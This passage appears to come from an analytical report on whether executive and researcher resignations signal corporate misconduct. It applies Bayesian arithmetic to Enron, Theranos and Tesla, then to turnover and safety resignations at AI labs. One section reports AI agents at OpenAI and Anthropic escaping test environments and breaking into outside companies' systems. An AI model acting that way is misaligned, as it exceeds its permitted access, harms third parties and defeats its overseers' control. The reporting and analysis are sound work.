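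Nobody has measured the likelihood ratio for a chief executive who quits after six months. If it were 3, which is higher than the ratio for any exit before the news in the studies above, the resignation would raise the probability of a restatement for irregularities within a year from the usual 1.57% to 4.6%. Someone who knew nothing else about Enron should therefore have become a little more wary.

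Some people did know more. The magazine writer Bethany McLean had asked in March 2001 how Enron made its money and found few people who could explain it. The short seller Jim Chanos had been betting against Enron's shares since November 2000 because of the company's accounts. If those doubts justified a 20% chance of serious misconduct, the same likelihood ratio of 3 would have raised it to 43%. Chanos told Congress that nothing is more alarming at a controversial company than the sudden, unexplained departure of its chief executive. He said this after Enron collapsed, but he had bet against it beforehand.

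Investors did not treat the news as proof of fraud. The share price fell from about $43 to just over $40 the next day, or about 6%. If the fall reflected only fear of fraud, and fraud would have made the shares worthless, investors raised their estimate of the probability of fraud by about six percentage points.

The day after Jeffrey Skilling resigned as Enron's chief executive, Sherron Watkins, a vice-president, wrote an unsigned letter to the chairman, Kenneth Lay. She predicted that his resignation would make people suspect the accounts. But she had worked on the transactions in question and already thought the accounting was wrong.

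Watkins's letter also helps to explain why Cliff Baxter, the vice-chairman, had resigned in May, officially to spend more time with his family. According to Watkins, he had complained strongly to Skilling about Enron's deals with partnerships run by its own finance chief, Andrew Fastow. Another executive, Thomas White, left the same spring to become Secretary of the Army. Outsiders could see that White had a new job, but they could not check Baxter's explanation, which is a common one and often true. Fastow, who was at the centre of the scheme, stayed until the company removed him in October.

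### Theranos before October 2015

Theranos, a Californian start-up, claimed it could run many medical tests on a few drops of blood. In October 2015 John Carreyrou reported in the *Wall Street Journal* that the technology did not work as advertised. In 2022 a jury convicted the founder, Elizabeth Holmes, of defrauding investors. Later accounts of the company describe a long series of resignations and firings.

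According to Carreyrou's *Bad Blood*, Holmes fired the finance chief, Henry Mosley, in 2006 after he objected to misleading demonstrations for investors. Two young employees, Tyler Shultz and Erika Cheung, left in 2014 after raising doubts about the tests' reliability. The laboratory director, Adam Rosendorff, resigned later that year over similar concerns.

Outsiders had little chance of seeing a pattern in these exits. Theranos was a private company, so it did not have to announce management changes, and its staff had signed confidentiality agreements. Anyone who pieced the list together from online profiles would have seen a start-up that lost its finance chief early on and some junior laboratory staff within a year of their joining. Many honest start-ups would look the same. There is also no good base rate for fraud at start-ups, because studies of restatements and SEC cases mostly cover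 listed companies.

Theranos had no finance chief for years after Mosley, so there were no resignations from that post to count, and a count of exits could have made the company look stable.

The employees' reports were much more informative than their departures. Shultz complained to a New York State regulator in 2014, Cheung wrote to a federal one in 2015, and Rosendorff was a source for Carreyrou. An investor who had heard from Rosendorff in 2014 would have had strong evidence of misconduct, while one who knew only that a laboratory director had changed jobs would have had almost none.

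### Exits that no accounting scandal followed

Tesla's chief accounting officer, Dave Morton, left in September 2018. Its finance chief, Deepak Ahuja, announced his retirement the following January, and its general counsel left in February after about two months in the job. These jobs are among the most relevant to an outsider looking for signs of false accounts, and short sellers circulated lists of departing Tesla executives as a warning about the company. Tesla announced no restatement for irregularities over the next five years.

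Whether Morton's exit counts as a false positive depends on what a forecaster took it to predict. Three weeks after it became public, the SEC sued Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, over tweets about taking the company private, and Musk and Tesla each paid $20 million to settle. Morton was reportedly unhappy about that plan, among other things. His exit was a false positive for anyone who had predicted false accounts, but a forecaster who had predicted only "trouble" could claim to have been right.

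Snap, the owner of Snapchat, is a simpler example. Its finance chief, Tim Stone, resigned in January 2019 after eight months. The company said he had no disagreement with it over accounting, but its shares fell about 14% the next day. As with Tesla, no restatement for irregularities followed in the next five years. Like any company, Tesla or Snap could have misconduct that nobody has found. The two cases are also hand-picked, so they show that false positives happen but not how often.

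### What case histories add

Defenders of case histories can reply that statistics miss how and why people leave. A dataset of executive departures based on company announcements would record that Baxter left for family reasons. Watkins's letter shows that someone can object to a transaction, lose the argument, and then leave quietly. Only a detailed account of Theranos would lead a researcher to ask whether companies that commit fraud leave the finance chief's job empty, because a study of departures would not count vacancies.

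Case histories are useful, partly because a single case can disprove a general claim. Fastow's long stay at Enron, for example, refutes the idea that guilty insiders always leave early. But a case can't show that the pattern it describes is unusual. That requires counting how often the same events happen at honest companies, where executives also lose arguments and leave quietly, and where some start-ups save money by having no finance chief.

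Documents from the time are better evidence than memories. Watkins wrote her letter before the collapse, so the collapse could not have influenced it. An interview with a former colleague years later is open to the same distortion that Fischhoff found in people's memories of their forecasts about Nixon.

### Forecasts, complete lists and blind raters

The simplest way to avoid falsely remembering that one foresaw a scandal is to write the forecast down at the time, with a probability, a deadline and an exact outcome, such as a 5% chance that the company restates for irregularities within a year. A single forecast proves little, since events with a 5% chance sometimes happen, but a set of forecasts can quickly expose exaggeration. If 30% of surprise exits really preceded a restatement, the chance of seeing no restatements after 20 independent exits would be less than one in a thousand.

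Small differences take far longer to detect. For an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference between the 1.9% restatement rate after a surprise exit and the 1.5% rate without one, a researcher would need roughly 16,500 firm-years with such an exit and as many without. A personal record of forecasts can therefore show that someone is wildly overconfident, but not whether exits signal a slightly higher risk of restatement.

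Researchers can avoid selecting on the outcome by choosing the companies, jobs and dates before looking at what happened, then recording everyone who left and everyone who stayed. Starting from a list of scandals omits companies that had none, and starting from resignations that made the news omits people who stayed or left without publicity. Listed companies' filings make it fairly easy to compile a complete record for directors and top executives. For private companies and more junior staff, researchers may have to use online profiles, which will miss some people.

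Using raters who don't know what followed can keep hindsight out of the judgement of which exits were suspicious. They would read the announcement and the press coverage up to that day, with names removed, for some companies that later had scandals and some that did not. Dividing the share of exits they called suspicious in the first group by the share in the second would give a likelihood ratio for a suspicious rating. Whoever assembles the files should not know the outcomes either, because that knowledge could affect which articles they include. The method works badly for famous cases, since most raters would recognise an energy company whose chief executive left after six months in 2001. Fischhoff avoided this problem by choosing events that his students were unlikely to know.

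Kamin and Rachlinski discuss a similar proposal for trials, in which jurors would judge how careful a defendant was before learning about the harm. They doubt that it is practical, partly because jurors would guess that an accident had happened. Raters judging insider exits could likewise guess that misconduct had followed, unless most of the files came from companies where nothing went wrong.

Warnings alone do not reliably correct hindsight bias. In one version of the drawbridge trial, the judge reminded jurors that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to think of other ways events could have turned out. The city was held liable by 56% of those jurors, compared with 58% of jurors who received no warning. Conklin (2022), in the law review article *I Knew It All Along*, is more hopeful about instructing jurors. Kamin and Rachlinski note that the methods that had worked in earlier studies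 made people state or write down reasons for other outcomes, and that even these only reduced the bias. A reader of a scandal's history can do the same by listing, for each resignation, the reasons that person might have had for leaving an honest company.

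## Who leaves AI labs, how many, and for what stated reasons

Only a small share of the people who leave AI labs say publicly that safety or ethics was the reason. At Anthropic, such people probably made up around 1% of leavers in the year to September 2026. That estimate is rough because labs don't publish complete lists of who left and who stayed, so outsiders have to rely on company filings and firms that track careers online.

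### Headcounts and turnover

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, according to its registration filing, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). A company must submit this filing before selling shares to the public and can be sued over false statements in it. The filing also shows that headcount had grown more than fivefold since the end of 2024 (Rai, *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*). In late 2023, Anthropic had 300 employees and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had 770 (Pasricha, *Pro Weekly*).

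The sources cited here give no current headcount for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or xAI. Meta reports its total staff but not the size of its AI unit. None of the five labs appears to publish a turnover rate, but two outside firms have estimated it for some of them.

SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, measured what share of each lab's employees were still there two years after joining. The figures cover 2023 and 2024 and come from its own data platform, which it advertises to start-ups. It relied on LinkedIn profiles. People who quit without a new job may be slow to update theirs, so retention could look too high. SignalFire left out xAI because it was too new. The Pragmatic Engineer newsletter repeats these rates rather than measuring retention independently.

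The other estimate comes from Zeki Data, a British data company that presumably benefits from publicity for its analysis. Zeki used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering roles at ten companies, and calculated hires per leaver. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports the results.

| Lab | Still there after two years (SignalFire) | Implied yearly exit rate | Hires per leaver (Zeki) | Implied yearly exit rate |
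|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% | 22 (2025) | 4% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | unclear |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% | 5.7 (2025) | 14% |
| Meta | 64% (whole company) | 20% | 3 (2025) | no growth figure |
| xAI | no figure | no figure | no figure | no figure |

The third column assumes that the same share of people leave in each of the two years. For Anthropic, that share is 1 − √0.80, or 10.6%.

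The last column takes more work, because hires per leaver depends on how fast a lab is growing as well as on how many people leave. If a lab hires *r* people for every one who leaves, its net growth is (*r* − 1) times its exits, so

yearly exit rate = growth rate / (*r* − 1)

Zeki estimates that research and engineering staff grew by 152% a year at Anthropic and 97% a year at OpenAI. As continuous rates, these are ln 2.52 = 0.92 and ln 1.97 = 0.68. Dividing them by the 2025 ratios of 21 and 4.7 gives annual exit rates of 4.4% for Anthropic and 14.4% for OpenAI. Both results are approximate because the growth rates seem to be averages since 2022. If OpenAI's research staff grew by only 50% in 2025, its exit rate would be about 9%.

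DeepMind's ratio of people joining to people leaving fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026. That could mean more people left or fewer joined. If DeepMind is still growing at its average rate of 27% a year, a ratio of 2 implies that 24% of its research staff leave each year. If growth has slowed to 10%, about 10% leave.

SignalFire and Zeki both find that people leave OpenAI at a higher rate than Anthropic, but their estimates for Anthropic differ by more than a factor of two. SignalFire counts all staff, while Zeki counts only technical staff, and their data cover different years. A plausible range for Anthropic is 4% to 11% a year, which is low compared with the 16% for finance chiefs at large US companies.

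Rapid growth also produces more resignations even when the exit rate stays the same. At 10.6% a year, a company of 300 people loses about 32, and a company of 5,300 loses about 560. Anthropic's growth should therefore produce a longer list of departures each year.

### Offers, shares, start-ups and reorganisations

Many people who leave go straight to a competitor. Of the technical staff who left DeepMind in the 12 months before Zeki's August 2026 count, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Five current and former DeepMind employees gave Nolan a mix of reasons for the recent exits: cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, frustration with Google's position in the AI race, low morale, and the appeal of shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they went public.

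Pay is the reason for leaving that outsiders can see most easily. In 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made personal offers to researchers at rival labs, according to OODA Loop. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to match them, saying that would be unfair to equally talented staff whom Meta had not approached. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that some researchers also want to cash in while their skills are scarce, because they expect AI systems to take over more of the work.

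Share sales alone could explain a rise in resignations at Anthropic during 2027. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed that November, existing shareholders planned to sell about 24 million of the 825 million shares on offer, or 3%. Most employees with shares will therefore presumably sell later, and those who stayed for the money will then have less reason to stay.

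Others leave to start companies. In August 2026 Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a 27-year veteran, left with three senior colleagues to found Discovery Loop. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, had already left to found Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round. Founders also leave start-ups. Four co-founders left Thinking Machines Lab within a year, according to Axios. At least half of xAI's twelve founders had left by February 2026, when Musk described a reorganisation that meant parting with some staff.

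Reorganisation matters at DeepMind as well. Google has focused the lab on improving and selling its Gemini models, and in 2025 DeepMind introduced tougher reviews and a six-month embargo for some research papers. A former engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google." This objection is to a company policy but is unrelated to safety.

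Ordinary turnover can produce losses that look dramatic. The 2021 AlphaFold2 paper, which described DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, names 29 authors. Nolan reports that 13 of them have since left and calls these losses heavy. At DeepMind's implied departure rate of 11.7% a year, 46% of any group would leave within five years, which is about 13 people out of 29.

A stated reason may also be incomplete. Lilian Weng, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, said in July 2026 that the role was taking a toll on her health and that she wanted a more focused job. According to Axios, The Information reported days later that she was rejoining OpenAI to work on *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. Both accounts could be true. Weng had also led safety research at OpenAI until late 2024, so a list of safety staff who quit OpenAI would have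 included her.

### OpenAI's safety teams in 2024

The highest estimated exit rate for any group of safety staff comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024. He told Fortune in August 2024 that the company had started the year with about 30 people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. He estimated that about 16 remained.

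At OpenAI's implied rate of 18% a year, a group of 30 would lose about four people in eight months, not 14. Kokotajlo is a critic of the company, and his figure is an estimate that depends on whom he counted as AGI safety staff, but it would have to be far off for the losses to be ordinary. The exits were probably not independent. In May OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which had worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people, after both its leaders left. That may have led to some of the later exits.

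Not all safety staff who leave do so over safety concerns. The people Fortune listed include John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who moved to Anthropic in August. He wrote that he wanted to focus on *alignment*, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, and that a lack of support for it at OpenAI was not his reason for leaving.

The two leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team left in the same week and gave very different accounts. Jan Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune later reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had never given the team the 20% of its computing power it had promised. Leike had not mentioned that promise in his posts. Ilya Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI safely. Many reporters still linked his exit to safety, because he had voted to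 remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, six months earlier.

Kokotajlo wrote that he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time it built AGI, which is a prediction about the company, not a description of anything it had done. He risked losing shares he valued at about 85% of his family's wealth by refusing to sign an exit agreement that would have stopped him from criticising OpenAI. After the press exposed the agreements in May, OpenAI said it would not enforce them. People who left before then had a strong reason to stay silent, so a count of public complaints from that period is probably too low.

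At least two others went public with safety concerns that year: William Saunders, who had left the Superalignment team in February, and Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher. Krueger wrote that she had resigned a few hours before learning that Sutskever and Leike were leaving, so their departures did not cause hers.

Suchir Balaji, who left OpenAI in August 2024, made the most direct accusation of law-breaking. He told the New York Times in October that the company had violated copyright law by training its models on protected work. His objections were ethical and legal, and he was not on the safety teams.

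### Four resignations in 2026

Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, posted his resignation letter on 9 February 2026. Headlines quoted his phrase "the world is in peril", but he wrote that the peril came from several connected crises, not just AI and biological weapons. He also wrote that people at Anthropic, himself included, faced constant pressure to set aside what mattered most. He said he might study poetry next. Readers who took the letter as a report of wrongdoing at Anthropic were inferring it, since he named no decision or incident.

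Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI the same day, as it began testing advertisements in ChatGPT, and explained why in a New York Times essay two days later. She worried that advertising would give OpenAI a reason to exploit what users had confided in the chatbot about their health, relationships and beliefs, though she did not think advertising was immoral. OpenAI had already announced the advertisements, so she was not revealing anything hidden. Several news reports nonetheless grouped her with Sharma in one wave of alarm about AI safety.

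Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September drew much more attention. He had worked on training AI models for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that he worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and not on a safety team. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him on both employers: "Neither company is acting responsibly." He wrote that OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff understood the risk but were caught in a race, believing that no rival would be as careful.

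Coxon therefore criticised a strategy that Anthropic's leaders defend in public, and he feared what the technology could do. In these reports, he does not allege a broken rule or a concealed incident. Each news summary kept a different part of his statement. ABC7 Los Angeles' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), which carried an Associated Press report, led with irresponsible companies, and Deutscher led with recursive self-improvement. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), an issue of the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic AI risk, gave the risk of human extinction as his reason.

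Two Anthropic employees who agreed with much of what Coxon wrote did not resign. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and called this his personal view. Samuel Marks, who leads another research team, also posted in a personal capacity. Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI safety leader quits, warning AI company's culture is broken* later attributed the 10% estimate to Anthropic rather than to Hubinger. Fear of the technology is common among people who stay. Nolan reports that more than 1,300 employees of leading labs signed a letter in July 2026 calling for tools to slow the pace of automated AI development.

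Zvi reports in *AI #195* that Coxon later promised to donate his Anthropic shares, which makes a financial motive less likely if he keeps the promise.

David Robinson left OpenAI around the start of October and explained why in an Atlantic article headlined "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". Formosa Deportiva describes him as a safety leader who had led the writing of the safety reports that accompany OpenAI's products, while Business Today's *'Not nearly careful enough'* calls him a safety employee. Robinson cited the July attack by a swarm of OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face, but he called it typical of the industry. He wanted labs to copy the layers of protection used in nuclear power and aviation. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

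The table sorts the main complaints by type. An entry in the second column means the person accused the employer of a specific act or failure.

| Person | Act by the employer | Policy or practice | The technology itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, OpenAI, 2024 | No | Expected irresponsible conduct later | Yes |
| Leike, OpenAI, 2024 | Too little computing power for his team | Products before safety | Yes |
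| Balaji, OpenAI, 2024 | Breach of copyright | Training on protected work | Partly |
| Sharma, Anthropic, 2026 | No | Pressure on values, unspecified | One danger among several |
| Hitzig, OpenAI, 2026 | No | Advertisements in ChatGPT | No |
| Coxon, Anthropic, 2026 | No | Racing to build powerful AI | Yes |
| Robinson, OpenAI, 2026 | Cited the Hugging Face attack | Lack of care | Yes |

Only Balaji alleged that his employer had broken the law.

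### Public resignations as a share of all exits

The filing allows a rough estimate of how many people left Anthropic. If headcount grew steadily after 2024, it was about 2,100 in September 2025 and averaged about 3,450 over the next 12 months. At exit rates of 4.4% to 10.6%, about 150 to 365 people left in that year. Sharma and Coxon make up 0.5% to 1.3% of those departures.

The New York Times reported that OpenAI had about 1,700 employees in September 2024, up from 770 in late 2023. With an average of about 1,235 employees and the 18% yearly exit rate, roughly 150 people would have left in the first eight months of 2024. Five of those who left (Kokotajlo, Leike, Saunders, Krueger and Balaji), or about 3%, publicly raised concerns about safety or ethics when they left or later that year. Counting all 14 exits in Kokotajlo's estimate instead would give 9%.

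No comparable headcount exists for OpenAI in 2026, but even a company of 1,700 would lose at least 245 people a year at the lower of the two exit rates in the table. Hitzig and Robinson would then be under 1% of the people leaving, and a smaller share if OpenAI has grown. The data do not allow an estimate for DeepMind, Meta or xAI.

These shares are minimums, because some people complain without getting press coverage and others leave quietly. Robinson wrote that he agreed with "other recently departed staff", who may include people not named here. If ten people had left Anthropic over safety in the year to September 2026, instead of two, the share would be between 3% and 7%. The count of all leavers includes sales and office staff, who rarely resign over AI risk. If a third of the leavers were researchers (an invented share), Sharma and Coxon would be 1.6% to 4% of that group.

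At its September 2026 size, Anthropic would lose between about 230 and 560 people a year at the same exit rates. If 1% of them publicly cited safety concerns when leaving, there would be two to six such resignations a year even if the company's conduct did not change.

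## What a departure from an AI lab says about the lab's conduct

At the exit rates estimated above, a lab of Anthropic's size would have roughly two to six public safety resignations a year even if its conduct never changed. If they came independently, at least one would occur in 86% of years at an average of two a year, and in almost every year at an average of six. If a safety resignation alone counts as a warning, there will therefore be a warning about any large lab nearly every year. The content of a resignation can be more informative if it concerns something outsiders can check.

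### What carries over from the company studies

Bayes' rule applies to any signal, so the same arithmetic works for departures from AI labs. Some of the qualitative findings probably apply too, namely that exits following bad news come too late to warn anyone, that departures with a shared cause count as one signal, and that many of the people responsible for misconduct stay.

The likelihood ratios of 1.2 to 1.6 do not carry over to AI labs because they mostly describe outside directors and false accounting. An AI researcher has probably never seen the lab's books, and false accounts are not what most outsiders fear from an AI lab. Access presumably still matters, so someone who ran a lab's tests for dangerous abilities is better placed to notice skipped tests than someone who sold subscriptions, but nobody has measured how much difference access makes.

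People who leave AI labs explain their reasons more freely than corporate directors do. Large US companies attributed only 4 of 3,825 director resignations to a disagreement, so an open accusation from a director would be rare. AI researchers publish letters and essays about leaving often enough that an observer has to look at what each one alleges.

Measuring a likelihood ratio for the labs would be very hard because there are so few of them. Suppose that two of five labs commit misconduct, and the same two have the most safety resignations. There are ten ways to choose two labs from five, so this match would occur by chance one time in ten. That is above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and no other split of five labs gives a lower probability. Following the labs for more years would help only a little, since they hire each other's staff and react to the same events.

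Researchers studying companies could also count restatements, which have a known date and follow accounting rules that bind every listed firm. AI safety has no counterpart, and people don't agree on what misconduct by a lab would be. Jacob Coxon thinks it irresponsible to race towards more powerful AI. If racing counts as misconduct, every leading lab is guilty and the base rate is 100%, so an exit can't make misconduct any more likely. If only law-breaking counts, most of what worries the people who leave is excluded. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made this complaint about whistleblower law in the June 2024 open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, writing that the law protects people who report illegal acts but that many of the risks that concerned them were not yet regulated.

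Exits can draw scrutiny to AI labs, as they may to listed companies. Hiscott and Hendrycks report that public attention to AI risk surged in the days after Coxon's post. If a journalist or regulator now finds that Anthropic broke a promise, the extra attention may be why they found it, and the same breach at a lab that drew less attention might never be discovered.

### Outcomes that someone could check

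A workable definition between those two extremes is that a lab commits misconduct if it breaks the law, breaks a safety commitment it has published, or misleads the public about either. This excludes the AI race itself, which is already public. For example, people know without any resignation that Anthropic is building powerful AI while warning about it.

California has made part of this definition a legal duty through SB 53, which came into force on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. The law covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The table lists outcomes that a forecaster could name in advance.

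| Outcome | Who could confirm it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of the lab's published safety framework | A court, or the lab itself | The lab can rewrite the framework |
| Misleading statement about compliance | A court | The law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith |
| Failure to report a critical safety incident within 15 days | California's Office of Emergency Services | Incident reports are confidential |
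| Broken public promise outside the framework | Journalists, former staff | Promises are often vague |

Anthropic has removed a pledge to halt development of its models if it fails to control their risks, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). A forecast that Anthropic would break that pledge can no longer be proved right or wrong. SB 53 requires a large lab that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so forecasters can at least specify which version they mean.

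The third outcome will be of little use for scoring exits. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report on critical safety incidents, but it will give only anonymised totals, so outsiders could not match an incident to the lab where people had resigned. The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. It covers death or injury after a model is stolen or its developer loses control of it, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely.

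OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power to its Superalignment team, which it reportedly never delivered, belongs in the last row. Jan Leike had complained about computing power when he resigned, so this is about the closest that any AI resignation has come to a confirmed hit. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fallout* (2024) considers and rejects two defences: that the 20% was open to interpretation, and that OpenAI could have delivered most of it in the fourth year. Still, a forecaster would have wanted the wording settled beforehand.

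State law may not last in its present form. Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, reports in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that Anthropic privately circulated a draft federal bill that would stop states from requiring labs to publish safety plans or report incidents. He writes that Anthropic has since promised to rewrite that part, though he is unsure how much it will concede.

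Outside inspectors could supply better data. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that Anthropic has agreed to give staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, "employee-like access" to its systems. OpenAI has run a pilot with METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit. Inspections that happen whether or not anyone has resigned avoid the bias created when exits attract scrutiny. But both arrangements have gaps. Anthropic asks its staff not to share the designs of its models, and METR said that OpenAI redacted some of the findings it could share.

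### Models that entered other companies' systems

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both admitted that their models had broken into other organisations' computers. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) describes an OpenAI agent that escaped a closed test environment and got into several outside systems, including the AI company Hugging Face's. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI took responsibility five days later. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during security tests. It blamed a "misunderstanding" with a testing partner, which had left the test environment connected to the internet.

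These events are serious and public, but they may not be the missing outcome that earlier exits might have predicted, because a careful lab can still have an accident and a reckless one can avoid it by luck. OpenAI said that it had "intentionally not enabled" safeguards during its test, but a lab may have good reason to switch them off when it wants to measure the most that a model can do. To call the incident misconduct, an investigator would have to show that OpenAI's own rules required better isolation, that managers had ignored a warning, or that the company hid what it knew. The break-in alone doesn't establish any of these. It may not qualify as a critical safety incident under SB 53 either, since nobody was hurt and the model was undergoing an evaluation at the time.

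The incidents also can't be used to test whether departures predict misconduct. OpenAI has the higher estimated exit rate of the two labs and, in 2024, had a larger share of leavers who complained in public. It doesn't follow that those exits foreshadowed the Hugging Face attack, or that exits mean nothing because Anthropic, with its lower turnover, had the same kind of incident in the same month. How often a lab has such incidents depends on how many security tests it runs and how capable its models are, and how often the public hears of them depends on who discloses what. Two labs are too few to separate these causes, and since both had an incident, there is no lab without one from which to estimate a false positive rate.

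Coxon told the Journal that METR's report on the Hugging Face attack had shocked him, and he resigned days later. David Robinson also cited the attack when he left OpenAI. Their exits were partly a result of the incident, like a finance chief's resignation after a restatement, so they could not have been used to forecast it.

### Two invented resignations

In this invented example, an observer starts by putting the chance of misconduct at a particular lab at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4.

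Suppose an observer puts the probability of misconduct at a lab at 20%, then learns that someone has resigned from the lab over safety. Suppose also that 90% of labs with misconduct have such a resignation in a year, and 70% of labs without misconduct do too. The likelihood ratio is 90/70, or about 1.3, and the probability of misconduct rises to 24%.

In the second case, the person who leaves names a checkable act, such as a test that the lab reported but never ran. Suppose such departures occur at 10% of labs with misconduct and 1% of labs without. The likelihood ratio is 10, so the odds of misconduct rise from 1:4 to 10:4, and the probability rises from 20% to 71%.

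Out of 1,000 imaginary labs, 200 of them with misconduct, the counts are:

| | Labs with misconduct | Labs without | Probability of misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some safety resignation | 180 of 200 | 560 of 800 | 24% |
| Resignation that names a checkable act | 20 of 200 | 8 of 800 | 71% |

The first result probably overstates how much a resignation should raise suspicion of a large lab. If a lab of Anthropic's size has a safety resignation in 95% of years without misconduct and 99% of years with it, a resignation raises the probability of misconduct only from 20% to 20.7%.

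The second result depends on the assumed 1% rate of false or mistaken accusations against clean labs. If the true rate were 3%, the probability would be 45%, and at 5% it would be 33%. People can be wrong in good faith about what colleagues on another team did, so a rate of a few per cent is plausible. An observer with a specific allegation can refine the 71% estimate by asking for the test records. The absence of such a resignation is only weak evidence that a lab is clean. It lowers the probability of misconduct from 20% to 18.5%, because 180 of the 200 labs with misconduct have no such resignation either.

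Few resignations come with a complaint specific to the lab. Suchir Balaji's accusation that OpenAI had infringed copyright was specific, and so was Leike's complaint about computing power. Coxon's complaint covered Anthropic's competitors too, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About the Dangers of AI Development* (2026), so it gives no reason to suspect Anthropic more than its rivals.

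Headlines tend to omit this distinction. The headline above Barrett's *AI safety shake-up* (2026) reported only that top researchers had quit the two labs, warning of risks.

### Why an AI exit might deserve more weight

Daniel Kokotajlo risked OpenAI shares worth nearly $2 million to speak out, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. They tell his story to argue for better legal protection, but it also bears on how strongly a public complaint suggests misconduct. A threat to someone's shares will silence mild critics first. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it silences nine in ten complaints at clean labs but only eight in ten where the leaver has seen misconduct. Public complaints then appear at 7% of clean labs and 18% of the others, and a complaint raises the observer's estimate of the chance of misconduct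 from 20% to 39%. Without the threat, it would raise the estimate only to 24%.

The sacrifice is good evidence that Kokotajlo meant what he said. It is weaker evidence of misconduct, because his claim was that he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly in the future. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted in 2024 that his only specific complaint in the press was about Microsoft, which some employees believed had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing. Microsoft denied it at the time. Platformer acknowledged that confidentiality agreements might explain why the charges seemed thin. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its record of providing safe systems.

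Insiders also know things that outsiders don't. The *Right to Warn* letter argues that labs hold much private information about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work, and have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. It concludes that current and former employees are "among the few people who can hold them accountable". The prominent AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

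Insiders have information that outsiders lack, which is a reason to listen to what they disclose. It is a much weaker reason to draw conclusions from a departure alone, which conveys none of that information. The argument has also weakened a little since 2024, when labs had only weak duties to tell governments anything. California's SB 53 now requires labs to publish safety frameworks and test summaries, and outside evaluators see some of what only employees saw before.

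Wiblin wants more staff to object loudly, and sometimes to quit and speak publicly, because labs fear losing the talent they need. This may well work. But if people quit to put pressure on a lab, their exits are evidence of strong disagreement, which may or may not come from discovering misconduct.

### Why it might deserve less

People who leave over safety are not a random sample of those who know the facts. They are presumably more alarmed than most of their colleagues, or have more savings, or had other reasons to go. If people who stay share the leaver's fear, as some of Coxon's colleagues did according to Nolan, the departure shows little about whether the fear is justified. An anonymous survey asking everyone on a safety team whether the lab has broken its own rules would be far better evidence than the views of the one person who left.

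A commenter on Mowshowitz's post thought Kokotajlo had little safety information to share that the world really needed. The commenter wrote that most of the criticism OpenAI was then facing concerned the exit agreements themselves.

Disagreement over strategy can also explain a departure without any misconduct. Someone who believes that advanced AI may kill everyone has reason to leave a lab that keeps every promise it has made. The labs' leaders often concede the danger and defend their strategy as the best one available, so the dispute is about judgement and both sides can be honest.

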